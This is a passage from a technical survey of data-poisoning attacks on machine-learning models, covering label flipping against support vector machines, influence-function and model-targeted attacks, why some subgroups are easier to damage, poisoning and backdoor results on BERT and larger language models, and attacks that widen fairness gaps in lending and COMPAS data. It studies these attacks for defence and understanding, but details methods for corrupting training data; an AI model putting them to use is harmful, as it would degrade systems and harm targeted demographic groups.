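Much of the early work concerned support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible on each side of the boundary. A kernel function allows the boundary to be curved. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study of how deliberately wrong labels affect these classifiers. The attacker uses rules of thumb to search for the set of label flips that most increases the error on separate validation data.

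A year later, Xiao and colleagues found a way to avoid the nested problem. Let $S$ be the clean training set, $S'$ the same set after the flips, and $f_S$ and $f_{S'}$ the classifiers trained on each. Their attacker solves

$$\min_{S'}\; g(S',f_{S'})-g(S',f_S),$$

where $g(S',f)$ is the loss of classifier $f$ on the corrupted set, plus a term that penalises complicated classifiers. The attacker therefore wants labels that look badly wrong to the original classifier but that a retrained classifier can fit well. The victim's training already minimises the first term, so the attacker and the victim now want the same thing, and a single minimisation can replace the contest between them.

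To solve it, Xiao and colleagues let each label be partly flipped, with a value between 0 and 1. The attacker trains a classifier on the current mixture, updates the values to suit that classifier, and repeats both steps until the values settle. This usually took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples. The attacker then flips the labels with the highest values until the budget runs out.

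In a simple test with 100 training points in two dimensions, the classifier trained on clean data had an error of 1.8 per cent. Twenty random label flips raised it to 1.9 per cent, flipping the 20 points nearest the boundary raised it to 6.9 per cent, flipping the 20 furthest from it raised it to 9.5 per cent, and the optimised flips raised it to 21.8 per cent. On many of ten real datasets, 20 optimised flips among 200 examples made a classifier with a curved boundary no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues also attacked a support vector machine designed to tolerate wrong labels, and chosen errors still badly degraded it, although random ones did not.

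*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy search instead. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the classifier each time, then keeps the flip that does the most damage on validation data and repeats the process from there. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, this takes 1,810 training runs, whereas an exhaustive search would take about $5\times10^{20}$. The attacker only needs to be able to retrain the model, so the method works in principle for any learning algorithm, but retraining a large model so many times would take a great deal of computation. The search can also miss flips that do little damage individually but a lot together.

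Flipping a fifth of the labels raised a linear classifier's error to 2.8 times its clean value on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 times on spam and 6 times on handwritten digits. These are worst-case figures, since the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm exactly. Paudice and colleagues also proposed a defence, which relabels examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours.

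That defence relies on the most damaging flips being far from the boundary, where a wrong label stands out. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, disagree that distant flips do the most damage. They argue that such flips are easy to spot and that support vector machines tolerate outliers fairly well. Their simulated attacker flips the labels of influential support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary runs. In the 2012 results, optimised flips did far better than simply choosing distant points or close ones. The damage depends on how the classifier responds to the whole set of flips, which distance from the boundary predicts only roughly.

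None of these experiments measured damage to a subgroup. Changing the attacker's objective to target one is easy in theory, but the attacker would also have to preserve accuracy outside the subgroup, which may rule out some of the most damaging label flips.

### Influence functions

An attacker who adds images can choose their pixels as well as their labels. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use calculus to make the images more damaging. In *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the features of a poisoned example in the direction that most increased the error on validation data. This direction depends on how the trained model will respond to the change, and finding that out would normally require retraining.

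Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the response without retraining. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the clean model. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss on a poisoned example, and $g_a$ the gradient of the average loss on correctly labelled members of the subgroup. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. If the poisoned example enters the training data with a small weight $\varepsilon$, the parameters move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_p$. The loss on the subgroup therefore changes by about

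$$-\varepsilon\,g_a^{\top}H^{-1}g_p.$$

The attacker calculates how each pixel affects this quantity, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. The inverse Hessian accounts for the fact that a pull of a given strength moves the parameters further in directions where the training loss is flatter.

The Hessian also makes the method slow. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have 64 million entries for Jagielski and colleagues' small face model, which has 8,000 trainable parameters, and about $1.8\times10^{16}$ for their large one. Approximations avoid writing out the whole matrix, but the calculations still take most of the running time.

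Jagielski and colleagues therefore proposed gradient optimisation, which needs less computation because it drops the Hessian from the formula. This assumes that the victim takes a single training step from the clean model. The attacker then only has to maximise $-g_a^{\top}g_p$, which means finding images that move the parameters as directly as possible towards higher loss on the subgroup's correct labels. The search starts from ordinary mislabelled images and takes 50 steps.

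They compared the methods on ten subgroups of the UTKFace photographs. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points.

| Model and method | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Small, gradient optimisation | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Small, influence functions | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| Large, plain flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
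| Large, gradient optimisation | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

On the small model, influence functions at a poisoning rate of 0.5 did almost twice as much damage as plain flipping did with four times as many examples. The gradient method did much less damage than influence functions, but took about 40 seconds per attack, compared with their average of 5.4 hours. The paper's introduction claims that gradient optimisation performs better than the influence attack, but in these results it was faster and did less damage.

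On the large model, gradient optimisation was no better than plain label flipping at any poisoning rate, and at a rate of 2 it did much less damage. The influence method hadn't completed its first step after five minutes, so a full attack of 250 steps would have taken more than 20 hours. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that influence functions become unreliable on deep networks. This makes sense, because both methods estimate the effect of small changes around the clean model, and retraining 134 million parameters can move the model far from that point. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that an attacker targeting a large model would benefit from anything more elaborate than mislabelling real photographs.

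Choosing similar targets also helps an attack based on influence functions. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues optimised a single training image to make a model misclassify 30 photographs of dogs, and repeated this for ten sets of 30. In the five most successful attacks, the model misclassified an average of 60 per cent of the photographs when each set came from one cluster, and 24 per cent when the photographs were chosen at random.

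Both methods need features that can change smoothly. Jagielski and colleagues used them only on images, because occupations in a census table and words in a film review can't be changed by small amounts. They required only that the altered pixel values remain valid, so a person inspecting the training data might notice some odd-looking images.

### Aiming for a particular model

Methods that improve examples in small steps can stop when no small change helps, even if a very different set of examples would do far more damage. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, avoid this by splitting the attack into two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model, for instance one that misclassifies the whole subgroup and otherwise resembles the clean model, and then looks for examples that will lead the victim's training to that model.

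Let $\theta_p$ be the target model and $\theta_t$ the model that the victim would get from the clean data plus the poison collected so far. The next example to add is the one with the largest difference in loss between them:

$$(x^*,y^*)=\arg\max_{x,y}\;\big[\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big].$$

The attacker searches for an example on which the current model has a much higher loss than the target model, because training on it pulls the current model towards the target. The attacker adds the example to the training data, retrains and searches again until no such example remains. The attacker doesn't need to fix the number of examples in advance, and can save time by adding two copies at each step. In one set of tests, this roughly halved the running time and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7 per cent.

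For models with a convex loss and suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), Suya and colleagues proved that the method converges. If $D$ is the clean training data and $\theta_c$ the clean model, the largest remaining difference in loss after $T$ added examples is at most

$$\frac{r(T)+L(\theta_p;D)-L(\theta_c;D)}{\gamma\,T}.$$

Here $L$ is the total loss on a dataset, $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the task and the target, and $r(T)$ grows only as fast as $\log T$. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds examples. It is also smaller if the target model fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does.

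### How many examples a target needs

Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which is easiest to follow without the regularisation terms. Suppose that adding $m$ poisoned examples $D_p$ makes training produce exactly $\theta_p$. Then no other model $\theta$ can have a lower total loss on the combined data:

$$L(\theta_p;D)+L(\theta_p;D_p)\;\le\;L(\theta;D)+L(\theta;D_p).$$

So the poisoned examples have to make up for whatever $\theta_p$ loses on the clean data. Each of them can contribute at most the largest difference in loss between the two models on any single example, which gives

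$$m\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta_p;D)-L(\theta;D)}{\max_{x,y}\,[\,\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\,]}.$$

For example, if the target model's total loss on the clean data is 500 higher than the clean model's, and no single example can make up more than 2.5 of that difference, the attacker needs at least 200 examples. Any model $\theta$ gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can compute one from each model produced during the attack and keep the highest.

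Suya and colleagues tested the attack on the Adult census data, with 15,682 training examples. They divided the data into 20 clusters, kept only the low-income people in each, and attacked the three groups on which the clean model made no test errors. The attack added 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163 examples to the training data of a linear support vector machine and cut its accuracy on each group to 0.5 per cent or less. The lower bounds on the number of added examples needed to produce the same models were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863, so no other method could have used many fewer. On two image tasks where the aim was to lower overall accuracy, the attack sometimes used about twice as many examples as the lower bound, which leaves more room for a better method.

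These attacks needed 12 to 14 per cent as many poisoned examples as clean ones, far more than the attacks on neural networks in the previous section. But Suya and colleagues had a different aim, complete failure on groups that the clean model handled perfectly, and a linear model has less freedom to treat one group differently from the rest. Their attacker also had more power, because it knew all the training data and could invent examples with any features.

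The bound applies to reproducing one particular model, which an attacker doesn't need to do. In the second group, accuracy had already fallen to 0.7 per cent after about 1,258 examples, well short of the 1,831-example bound for the final model. A developer can't treat the bound for one target model as a safe level of corruption, because an attacker may need fewer examples to produce another model that also fails on the subgroup.

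Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, show that the choice of target model can greatly change how many poisoning examples an attack needs. They attacked the same subgroup in a two-dimensional artificial dataset twice, using two target models that both misclassified all of it. Each attack ran until the victim's model misclassified half the subgroup, which took 87 examples with one target model and 647 with the other.

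The target model that took fewer poisoned examples to reach had a lower loss on the clean data. The other target also differed from the clean model in ways unrelated to the subgroup, and the attacker needed examples to produce those differences while correctly labelled data counteracted them. The extra loss on clean data appears in both Suya and colleagues' convergence formula and their lower bound, which points to the same cause. Rose and colleagues found that this loss difference also helps to predict which subgroups are easy to attack.

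No known method finds the best target model directly. Rose and colleagues trained candidate target models on data with flipped labels, aiming for subgroup error rates of 50 to 100 per cent, and preferred those with the lowest loss on clean data. They then ran the attack again with the first poisoned model as the new target. This second round produced the most efficient attack on 3,736 of 12,317 artificial subgroups, but on only 3 of 2,736 subgroups in the Adult data. In most cases, the number of examples used was already close to the smallest lower bound for any target they tried, so an attacker who wants to use fewer examples would probably gain more from finding better targets than from refining how examples are chosen.

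## Why some subgroups are easier to attack than others

The same attack can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on one subgroup and hardly affect another. Rose and colleagues point out that in Jagielski and colleagues' census experiments, the damage differed by as much as 44 percentage points across ten groups. The simplest theory assumes a model that treats every subgroup separately, so the attacker only has to outnumber the subgroup's own correct labels. Real models apply what they learn from one subgroup to others, so the difficulty of an attack depends much more on the data around the subgroup and on how flexible the model is.

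### Data as a mixture of small subgroups

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) tries to explain why neural networks predict well even though they fit almost every training label, including wrong ones. It treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, shown close up, half hidden by leaves or against the sky. A few subgroups are common, but a long tail of others are rare, and many of these appear only once in the training data. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup.

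If a subgroup has only one training example and nothing else in the data reveals its label, the learner has to memorise that label or risk getting the whole subgroup wrong. Some of these labels are useless because the subgroup is so rare that it hardly ever comes up again. But one example isn't enough to determine how rare its subgroup is, so the learner does best to memorise all such labels. In Feldman's illustration, a learner that didn't do this would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

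Memorising one label helps with the rest of the subgroup only if the learner tends to make similar predictions for all its members, which Feldman calls coupling. Coupling also lets poison spread, because a wrong label affects the other members just as a correct one does. Feldman argued that coupling comes naturally to methods that copy the label of the nearest training example. He showed that it holds for linear classifiers with many features if the subgroups differ enough, and he thought it likely for deep neural networks. His subgroups depend on how the learner represents the data, so they need not match categories that people would recognise.

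The theory also assumes that rare subgroups make up a sizeable part of the data and that few labels are wrong. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues simplified Feldman's model to prove that some subgroup attacks are impossible to defend against. In their model, each of $n$ training examples belongs to exactly one of $k$ subgroups and has one of two labels. The learner is given each example's subgroup and assigns one label to the whole subgroup. The learner is locally dependent if it chooses that label using only the subgroup's own training labels. It must choose the subgroup's majority label to make as few training errors as possible.

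Since $k$ subgroups share $n$ examples, the smallest has at most $n/k$ members. Suppose $a$ of them have one label and $b$ have the other. The attacker copies every member and gives each copy the opposite label, which brings both totals to $a+b$. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the original labels from the added ones, because the set would be the same if the added labels were the genuine ones. Any rule for breaking the tie gives the wrong answer in one of these two cases. One more opposite label changes the majority, and the learner gets the whole subgroup wrong.

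Under the published theorem, the attacker needs to add at most $n/k$ examples, although strictly they may need one more to break the tie. With $n=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, the smallest subgroup has at most 100 members, so 101 added examples are enough, about 1 per cent of the data.

The attack needs fewer added examples if subgroups vary in size. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest subgroup's share of the population. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 per cent, a training set of $n=10{,}000$ examples will contain about 20 of its members, and $2\gamma n=40$ added examples will almost certainly outnumber them. Jagielski and colleagues put the probability at $1-e^{-\gamma n/2}$ or more. The standard form of the inequality behind their proof gives a slightly weaker bound of $1-e^{-\gamma n/3}$, which is still above 99.8 per cent here.

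*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to every subgroup and to attackers who flip existing labels. The formal statement allows for $2\gamma n$ flips, about twice the subgroup's likely size, but the argument works with flips to only a little over half the members' labels, as in the idealised email group.

Gupta and colleagues also defined degrees of local dependence. Their quantity $\delta$ limits how much the learner's predictions for a training example can differ from its predictions for the subgroup as a whole. The theorem covers only $\delta=0$, where there is no difference. They expect learners with a small $\delta$ to be vulnerable too, but they didn't prove it.

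Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their theorem. First, real learners may not decide locally. At a poisoning rate of 2, a fully local learner would have failed completely on the attacked subgroup, but none of the models in their experiments did. Second, the theorem covers only defences that work without human input. A developer can find out which of the conflicting labels are right by having people carefully label a separate, diverse set of examples. That set has to include enough members of the attacked subgroup, so the developer needs some idea of which subgroups an attacker might choose.

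Experiments do not fit well with either of two predictions that assume fully local learners, for which subgroup size would be nearly all that mattered. The first is that a subgroup with twice as many members would need twice as many poisoned examples. The second is that every subgroup with consistent labels would fail at a poisoning rate just above 1.

### The influence of surrounding data

Rose and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines with the model-targeted attack described in the previous section, which steers training towards a model that fails on the subgroup. They measured difficulty as the number of poisoned examples needed to make the victim model misclassify half the subgroup, divided by the size of the whole clean training set. In earlier trials that required the model to misclassify every member of the subgroup, a few unusual members often determined the result.

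The researchers first created 1,430 artificial datasets with two features, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. Where the clean model was inaccurate, nearly all subgroups were easy to attack. Many points in these datasets lie close to the model's decision boundary, so a small shift changes their predicted labels. In one of them, the hardest subgroup they illustrate needed poison equal to only 3.5 per cent of the training data. Difficulty varied much more where the two classes were well separated. Four subgroups from one such dataset needed poison equal to between about 5 and 36 per cent of the training data.

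A subgroup's position within its class explains much of this variation, as the earlier argument about separability suggests. A 2022 interactive article by the same researchers, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, shows that a subgroup at the outer edge of its class was easy to attack, while one in the middle required more than 800 poisoned examples.

Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between how hard a subgroup is to attack and its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, or the clean model's loss on it. Their results also don't support, as a general rule, Jagielski and colleagues' suggestion that subgroups near the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, might be easier to attack. Two subgroups in the same artificial dataset had similar sizes, lay at about the same distance from the boundary and had perfect clean accuracy, yet attacking one took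 only half as many poisoned examples as attacking the other.

The measure that did predict difficulty was the loss difference. This is the amount by which a target model's loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's, and Rose and colleagues took the smallest value among target models that failed on at least half the subgroup. If $\theta_p$ is that target model, $\theta_c$ the clean model and $G$ the subgroup, the total difference has two parts:

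$$\sum_{i\in G}\big[\ell_i(\theta_p)-\ell_i(\theta_c)\big]+\sum_{i\notin G}\big[\ell_i(\theta_p)-\ell_i(\theta_c)\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$. The first sum is the extra loss on the subgroup itself, which tends to grow with the number of members. The second is the extra loss on everyone else. A fully local learner can fail on one subgroup without changing any other prediction, so its second sum is zero and size determines the cost. A linear model can rarely do this, and for a subgroup surrounded by similar data the second sum may be much larger than the first.

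The lower bound in the previous section shows that the poison has to make up for both sums. Accuracy and loss on the subgroup show how far its members lie from the decision boundary, but not what else would change if the boundary moved.

The pattern also appeared in the Adult census data. Rose and colleagues formed groups of low earners who shared up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex, and attacked the 2,736 groups on which the clean model didn't already fail. Loss difference was again highly correlated with difficulty, while size and clean accuracy were not. Two of the groups were women in clerical jobs who differed only in their recorded relationship status. The groups were similar in size and the clean model classified both perfectly, but the attack needed poison equal to 7 per cent of the training set (roughly 1,100 examples) for the group recorded as "not in family" and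 only 2 per cent (roughly 310) for the group recorded as "unmarried".

Rose and colleagues found no general rule for which kinds of people are at risk. Among selected groups of similar size that the model classified perfectly before poisoning, an attack was easier if more high earners shared the group's attributes. This makes sense because the attacker wanted the model to predict high incomes, and these people's correct labels already favoured that prediction. Difficulty still varied widely among groups where high earners made up 20 to 30 per cent of the people with those attributes.

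Loss difference is better for explaining an attack's difficulty than for predicting it, because computing loss difference requires training models that fail on the subgroup, which is also the first step of the attack. Some correlation was to be expected, since the convergence of the attack used to measure difficulty also depends on loss difference. A different attack might rank the subgroups differently. A developer with a list of important subgroups could still compute the loss difference for each, and would learn more from it than from their sizes or clean accuracy.

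### Larger models and the smallest subgroups

Gupta and colleagues tested neural networks and simpler models in 1,626 poisoning experiments. They flipped labels instead of adding examples, and their poisoning rate is the ratio of flipped labels to correct labels remaining in the subgroup. At a rate of 1, half the subgroup's labels are wrong, and at a rate of 2, two-thirds are. A fully local learner would get the whole subgroup wrong at a rate of 2, so the damage at that rate is also a rough test of how local a model is.

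The table shows the relative increase in average target damage from the smallest model to the largest, not the difference in percentage points.

| Dataset and task | Models | Subgroups defined by | Extra damage at rate 1 | Extra damage at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, predicting income | Logistic regression and simple neural networks | Ethnicity, gender and education | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments, detecting toxic online comments | Four BERT language networks | Toxicity and the people or topic mentioned | 27% | 45% |
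| CelebA, classifying celebrities' photographs by gender | Three ResNet image networks | Age, hair, skin tone, build and beard | 0% | 22% |

The results fit Jagielski and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn boundaries specific to each subgroup. Gupta and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional artificial data. Poison hardly moved the straight boundary of logistic regression, because correctly labelled neighbours held it in place, but a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned subgroup. More capacity reduces the second sum in the loss difference, which is the loss from failing on the subgroup while still fitting everything else.

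This trend had many exceptions. At a rate of 2, the largest CivilComments model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 subgroups. For the photographs, the same was true on 6 of 8 subgroups.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. One consisted of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists. When two-thirds of them were labelled as toxic, the smallest model, BERT Tiny, lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on the subgroup, while BERT Medium lost 82. For the largest subgroups, the models differed by only 1 or 2 points at high poisoning rates, because the poison was enough to change even a rigid model. Attacks did little damage to the smallest subgroups under any model, averaging 4 points for the comments and 9 for the photographs.

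Size doesn't account for all the differences even within this study. For a subgroup of 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, the gap between models was at most 22 points, compared with 80 points for the comments about Buddhists. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise some subgroups more readily than others.

The damage also varied by dataset. For a subgroup that made up 3 per cent of the training data, the largest model lost up to 80 points on Adult, about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is because the census data record ethnicity and gender directly and the comments usually contain a few telling words, whereas an image model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, models and amounts of data, so the comparison can't confirm it.

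### Comparing the results on subgroup size

Rose and colleagues found that a subgroup's size doesn't predict how hard it is to attack, while Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups are damaged more. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what each study held constant. Rose and colleagues fixed the damage at half the subgroup and counted the poison needed. Gupta and colleagues fixed the ratio of poison to clean members and measured the damage, so larger subgroups received more poison. With two poisoned members for each clean one, a subgroup of 37 comments has about 25 wrong labels, one of 314 has 209 and one of 5,541 has almost 3,700. The largest CelebA subgroup has over 60,000 photographs, so its 40,000 wrong labels are about a quarter of the whole training set, which makes the attack hard to hide.

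Suppose corrupting any subgroup took about 200 wrong labels, whatever its size. Using their respective methods, Rose and colleagues would then find no relation between size and difficulty, while Gupta and colleagues would find little damage to small subgroups, heavy damage to large ones and a threshold in between, which is roughly what they did find. The real number varies far more between subgroups, but the example shows that both findings can be true. Neither fits a fully local learner, for which the number of wrong labels needed would be proportional to the subgroup's size.

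How a subgroup is defined also affects how easy it is to attack. Small subgroups defined by human annotations can be vulnerable, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on them appear to be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues did considerable damage to models' performance on census groups of no more than 100 people, and often did more on small clusters of images. A whole class can also be small and vulnerable. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, 48 flipped labels ruined a model's performance on trucks, which made up only about 3 per cent of its data.

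Small annotated groups probably suffered less in Gupta and colleagues' experiments because their members were not close together in the model's internal representation. Older people with blond hair and pale skin may have little else in common in their photographs. A large network can memorise a wrong label for each training photograph without applying it to new photographs of similar people. In that case, the coupling Feldman describes would be weak. Groups formed by clustering largely avoid this problem because their members are similar by construction.

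### Newer evidence on model size

Jagielski and colleagues saw more damage in most of their larger models, although the models they compared differed in more than size. More flexible models aren't always more vulnerable. Random forests can draw more complicated boundaries than linear classifiers, yet they held up much better when Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random. Averaging over many trees probably gives less protection when the wrong labels are concentrated in one subgroup and all push in the same direction.

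Most recent tests of the effect of model size use language models. Among these, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* comes closest to testing a subgroup attack. It compares Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on ordinary instructions plus a small number of prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic, stereotyped replies. The poisoned models became more toxic on prompts in that dialect but changed comparatively little on the same prompts in Standard American English. The effect was stronger in the larger model, which is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the toxicity of a reply isn't directly comparable with a classifier's error rate.

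Larger language models also seem more vulnerable to attacks that don't target a subgroup of users or cases. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoned data targeting 30 public figures worked for more of those figures in a model with 27 billion parameters than in models with 4 or 12 billion. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, reports that the larger ones seemed more sensitive to poison that taught them secret responses. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and others in which larger language models were generally more vulnerable to backdoors, except in the Gemma-2 family.

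*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides the main evidence against a general trend. A fixed number of poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on much more clean data, over 20 times as much in the most extreme case. The larger models were therefore about as vulnerable as the small ones when measured by the number of poisoned documents needed, but far more vulnerable when measured by the share of training data.

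This result probably doesn't carry over to subgroup attacks. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. But a larger clean dataset usually contains more correctly labelled members of any subgroup, and more similar cases outside it. An attacker would therefore probably need more poisoned examples as the dataset grew, unless the larger model's flexibility offset the effect of the extra clean data. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to vary model size and the amount of clean data independently while attacking the same subgroup.

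## Attacks that widen the gap between demographic groups

The attacks described so far aim to make a model err more often on one subgroup. Other attacks aim to make a model treat two groups differently, for example by approving more loans for men and fewer for women. These attackers measure success by a fairness gap, the difference between the groups in a chosen rate, such as the approval rate. The gap can widen without any new mistakes about the disadvantaged group, because wrongly favouring the other group also widens it. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues suggest two motives in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020). Someone might profit from biased credit decisions, or might want to discredit a government agency's model by making it look unfair.

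### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires a model to make the favourable decision equally often in both groups. Equalised odds compares only people who have the same correct label, so creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must applicants who would default. Let $\hat y=1$ be the favourable decision, $y$ the correct label and $a$ the group. The two gaps are

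$$\text{Parity gap}=\big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=0)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=1)\big|,$$

$$\text{Odds gap}=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y,\,a=0)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y,\,a=1)\big|.$$

A weaker version called equal opportunity looks only at people with $y=1$, such as the creditworthy applicants.

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers, with these results:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
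| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 600 | 100 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 540 | 90 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 20 | 10 |

In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of those who repaid and 10 per cent of those who defaulted, so the odds gap is zero. But a larger share of the minority defaulted, so the model approves 70 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority, a parity gap of 20 percentage points.

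An attacker now picks 20 minority borrowers whom the model approves and flips their labels from "repaid" to "defaulted". Suppose the retrained model refuses these 20 people and makes the same decisions as before about everyone else. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| | Parity gap | Odds gap, correct labels | Odds gap, corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 0 | – |
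| Labels flipped, model unchanged | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| After retraining | 30 | 20 | 2.5 |

Flipping labels changes the measured odds gap at once, because the lender uses the labels to compute it. The parity gap depends only on decisions and group membership, so it stays the same until the model changes. After retraining, the model's decisions now match the false labels, so the lender who checks equalised odds on the corrupted records finds a gap of 2.5 points when the real gap is 20. Accuracy on the correct labels has fallen from 90 to 88 per cent.

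### Poison that pulls two groups apart

The attack in Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the two nested optimisations described earlier, with a new goal for the attacker. The attacker takes a clean validation set and pretends that the correct label is positive for everyone in the unprivileged group and negative for everyone in the privileged group. Then they look for poison that gives the retrained model a high loss on these invented labels:

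$$L=\sum_{\text{unprivileged}}\ell(x,+1)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{privileged}}\ell(x,-1).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of unprivileged people divided by the number of privileged people, so both groups count equally. The loss is high when the model refuses unprivileged people and approves privileged people. It is a smooth substitute for the disparate impact ratio, which divides the unprivileged group's approval rate by the privileged group's. US employment regulators use a threshold of 0.8 for that ratio. In the lending example, the ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

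The attacker picks examples at random, flips their labels, and then adjusts their features by gradient ascent. Flipping the labels matters because an example that the model already classifies correctly may have a gradient close to zero, in which case gradient ascent would barely change its features.

Solans and colleagues first tested the attack on artificial data, where it widened the gap in every setting, and more so where the two groups already differed a lot. Mistaken refusals in the unprivileged group became rarer, but mistaken approvals in the privileged group rose by more than those refusals fell. A developer looking for extra harm to the unprivileged group would have found none, even though that group was now worse off relative to the privileged group.

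They then used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which records whether police rearrested each person within two years. Here the attack increased both unfavourable errors for the unprivileged group and favourable errors for the privileged group. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. An attacker without access to the victim's model could still widen the gap by optimising the poison on a substitute model, but above about 20 per cent poison this attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy sharply. Poison optimised for logistic regression also worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but less well on decision trees and random forests.

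Mehrabi and colleagues proposed a simpler method, the anchoring attack, that needs no gradients. The attacker picks someone in the advantaged group with a negative label and adds poisoned examples close to that person, in the same group but with positive labels. The attacker also picks someone in the disadvantaged group with a positive label and adds nearby examples from that group with negative labels. This shifts the decision boundary in opposite directions for the two groups. In the experiments the distance was zero, so the poisoned examples were copies of real people's data with the wrong label, much like those Jagielski and colleagues used against a single subgroup. Picking people with many similar neighbours spreads the effect further, though moving the boundary past all those neighbours may take more poison.

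Their other attack uses influence functions to maximise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i),$$

where $z_i$ is person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is the average of these values and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the signed distance from the decision boundary. This is the covariance between group and distance, so raising it pushes the groups to opposite sides. On COMPAS and two other datasets, about credit and drug use, with gender as the group, this attack widened the gap most. Anchoring was faster and usually cost less accuracy. It also beat the loss of Solans and colleagues in most cases, although that comparison used the loss inside Mehrabi and colleagues' own optimiser.

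### How much accuracy a wide gap costs

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) aimed for the widest possible gap, where the model predicts a positive label for everyone in the advantaged group and a negative label for everyone in the disadvantaged group. They proved that an attacker with unlimited poisoned data can force a naive Bayes classifier to behave this way. The classifier scores each label by multiplying its overall frequency by the frequency of each of the person's feature values among people with that label. The attacker adds training examples of advantaged people with positive labels and disadvantaged people with negative labels, keeping the two labels equally common and choosing the other features so that they no longer help to predict the label. In the limit, only group membership affects the prediction.

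The attacker works in rounds. In each round, they train a surrogate model on the clean data and the poison added so far, find real people whose prediction doesn't yet match their group, and add copies of their records with matching labels. They use an estimate of the current disparity to choose which group to add to next. In the experiments, the attacker built 100 candidate datasets this way and kept the one with the best score, which rewarded unfairness and penalised lost accuracy.

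Chan and Tong tested four types of model on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues. The table shows their COMPAS results when the attacker adds one poisoned example for every clean one. It compares their attack with random anchoring that also chooses the most unfair candidate. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, Chan and Tong | Odds gap, Chan and Tong | Accuracy, anchoring | Odds gap, anchoring |
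|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 | +77.5 | −6.5 | +37.3 |
| Logistic regression | −28.1 | +77.0 | −13.4 | +66.5 |
| Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −4.4 | +15.9 | −5.5 | +5.3 |

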